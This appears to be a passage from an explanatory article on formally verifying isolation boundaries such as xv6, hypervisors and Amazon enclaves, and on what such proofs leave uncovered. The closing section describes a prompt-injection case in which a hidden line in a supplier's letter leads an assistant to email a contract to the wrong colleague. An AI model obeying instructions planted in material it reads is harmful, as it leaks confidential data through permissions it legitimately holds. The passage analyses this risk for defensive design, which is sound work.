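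**Large existing systems.** A million lines of code is about 150 times as much as xv6. Verifying that much code would take two people and their agents about 42 years if the work grew in proportion to the code's size, and more than 6,000 years if it grew with the square of the size, as Heiser says of specifications. Better models and a modular design could reduce these figures enormously, so they aren't forecasts, but Linux has many millions of lines and its developers change it every day. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used software with fewer than 200,000 lines as a safer bet, and recommends other kinds of protection for the rest.

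Frequent changes used to be an obstacle to verifying even small programs. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has verified a cryptographic library but must update it cautiously because each review takes so long. The xv6 results suggest that this obstacle is shrinking. The researchers updated their proof for 26 new versions of the kernel, and the 25 updates they could measure took 1.8% of the agents' total time.

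Isolation boundaries are well suited to AI-written proofs because designers already keep them small and a single boundary protects many customers. More hypervisors and monitors seem likely to get proofs within a few years. Containers are harder to verify because they depend on all of Linux. A company that wants a verified boundary soon would do better to move its tool runners into small virtual machines than to wait for a proof of Linux.

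### The program inside the boundary

A proof of isolation doesn't cover how the isolated program will behave. This is explicit in the xv6 theorem for unverified programs, which a user can run in a sandbox. Such a program can't damage the kernel or change files it wasn't given access to, but it may print anything until the computer restarts.

A language model is a program of this kind. Suppose the company moves the tool runner to a virtual machine on Graviton5, and every assumption in Amazon's proof is true. Code the model writes then can't use the verified calls to reach another customer's memory. But if a line hidden in a supplier's letter causes the assistant to email a contract to the wrong colleague, the message leaves through the virtual machine's own network connection. The engine has worked correctly, because the tool runner was allowed to read the contract and use the network.

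The boundary also does not protect components on the same side from each other. Trail of Bits advises customers to treat an entire Amazon enclave as compromised if any component in it is compromised, so the tool runner should not run in the same enclave as the search service and its credentials.

Amazon's enclaves can also sign a record of the software they are running. For a language model, this can confirm that the weights are the approved ones, but not that the model will ignore instructions in a letter it reads.
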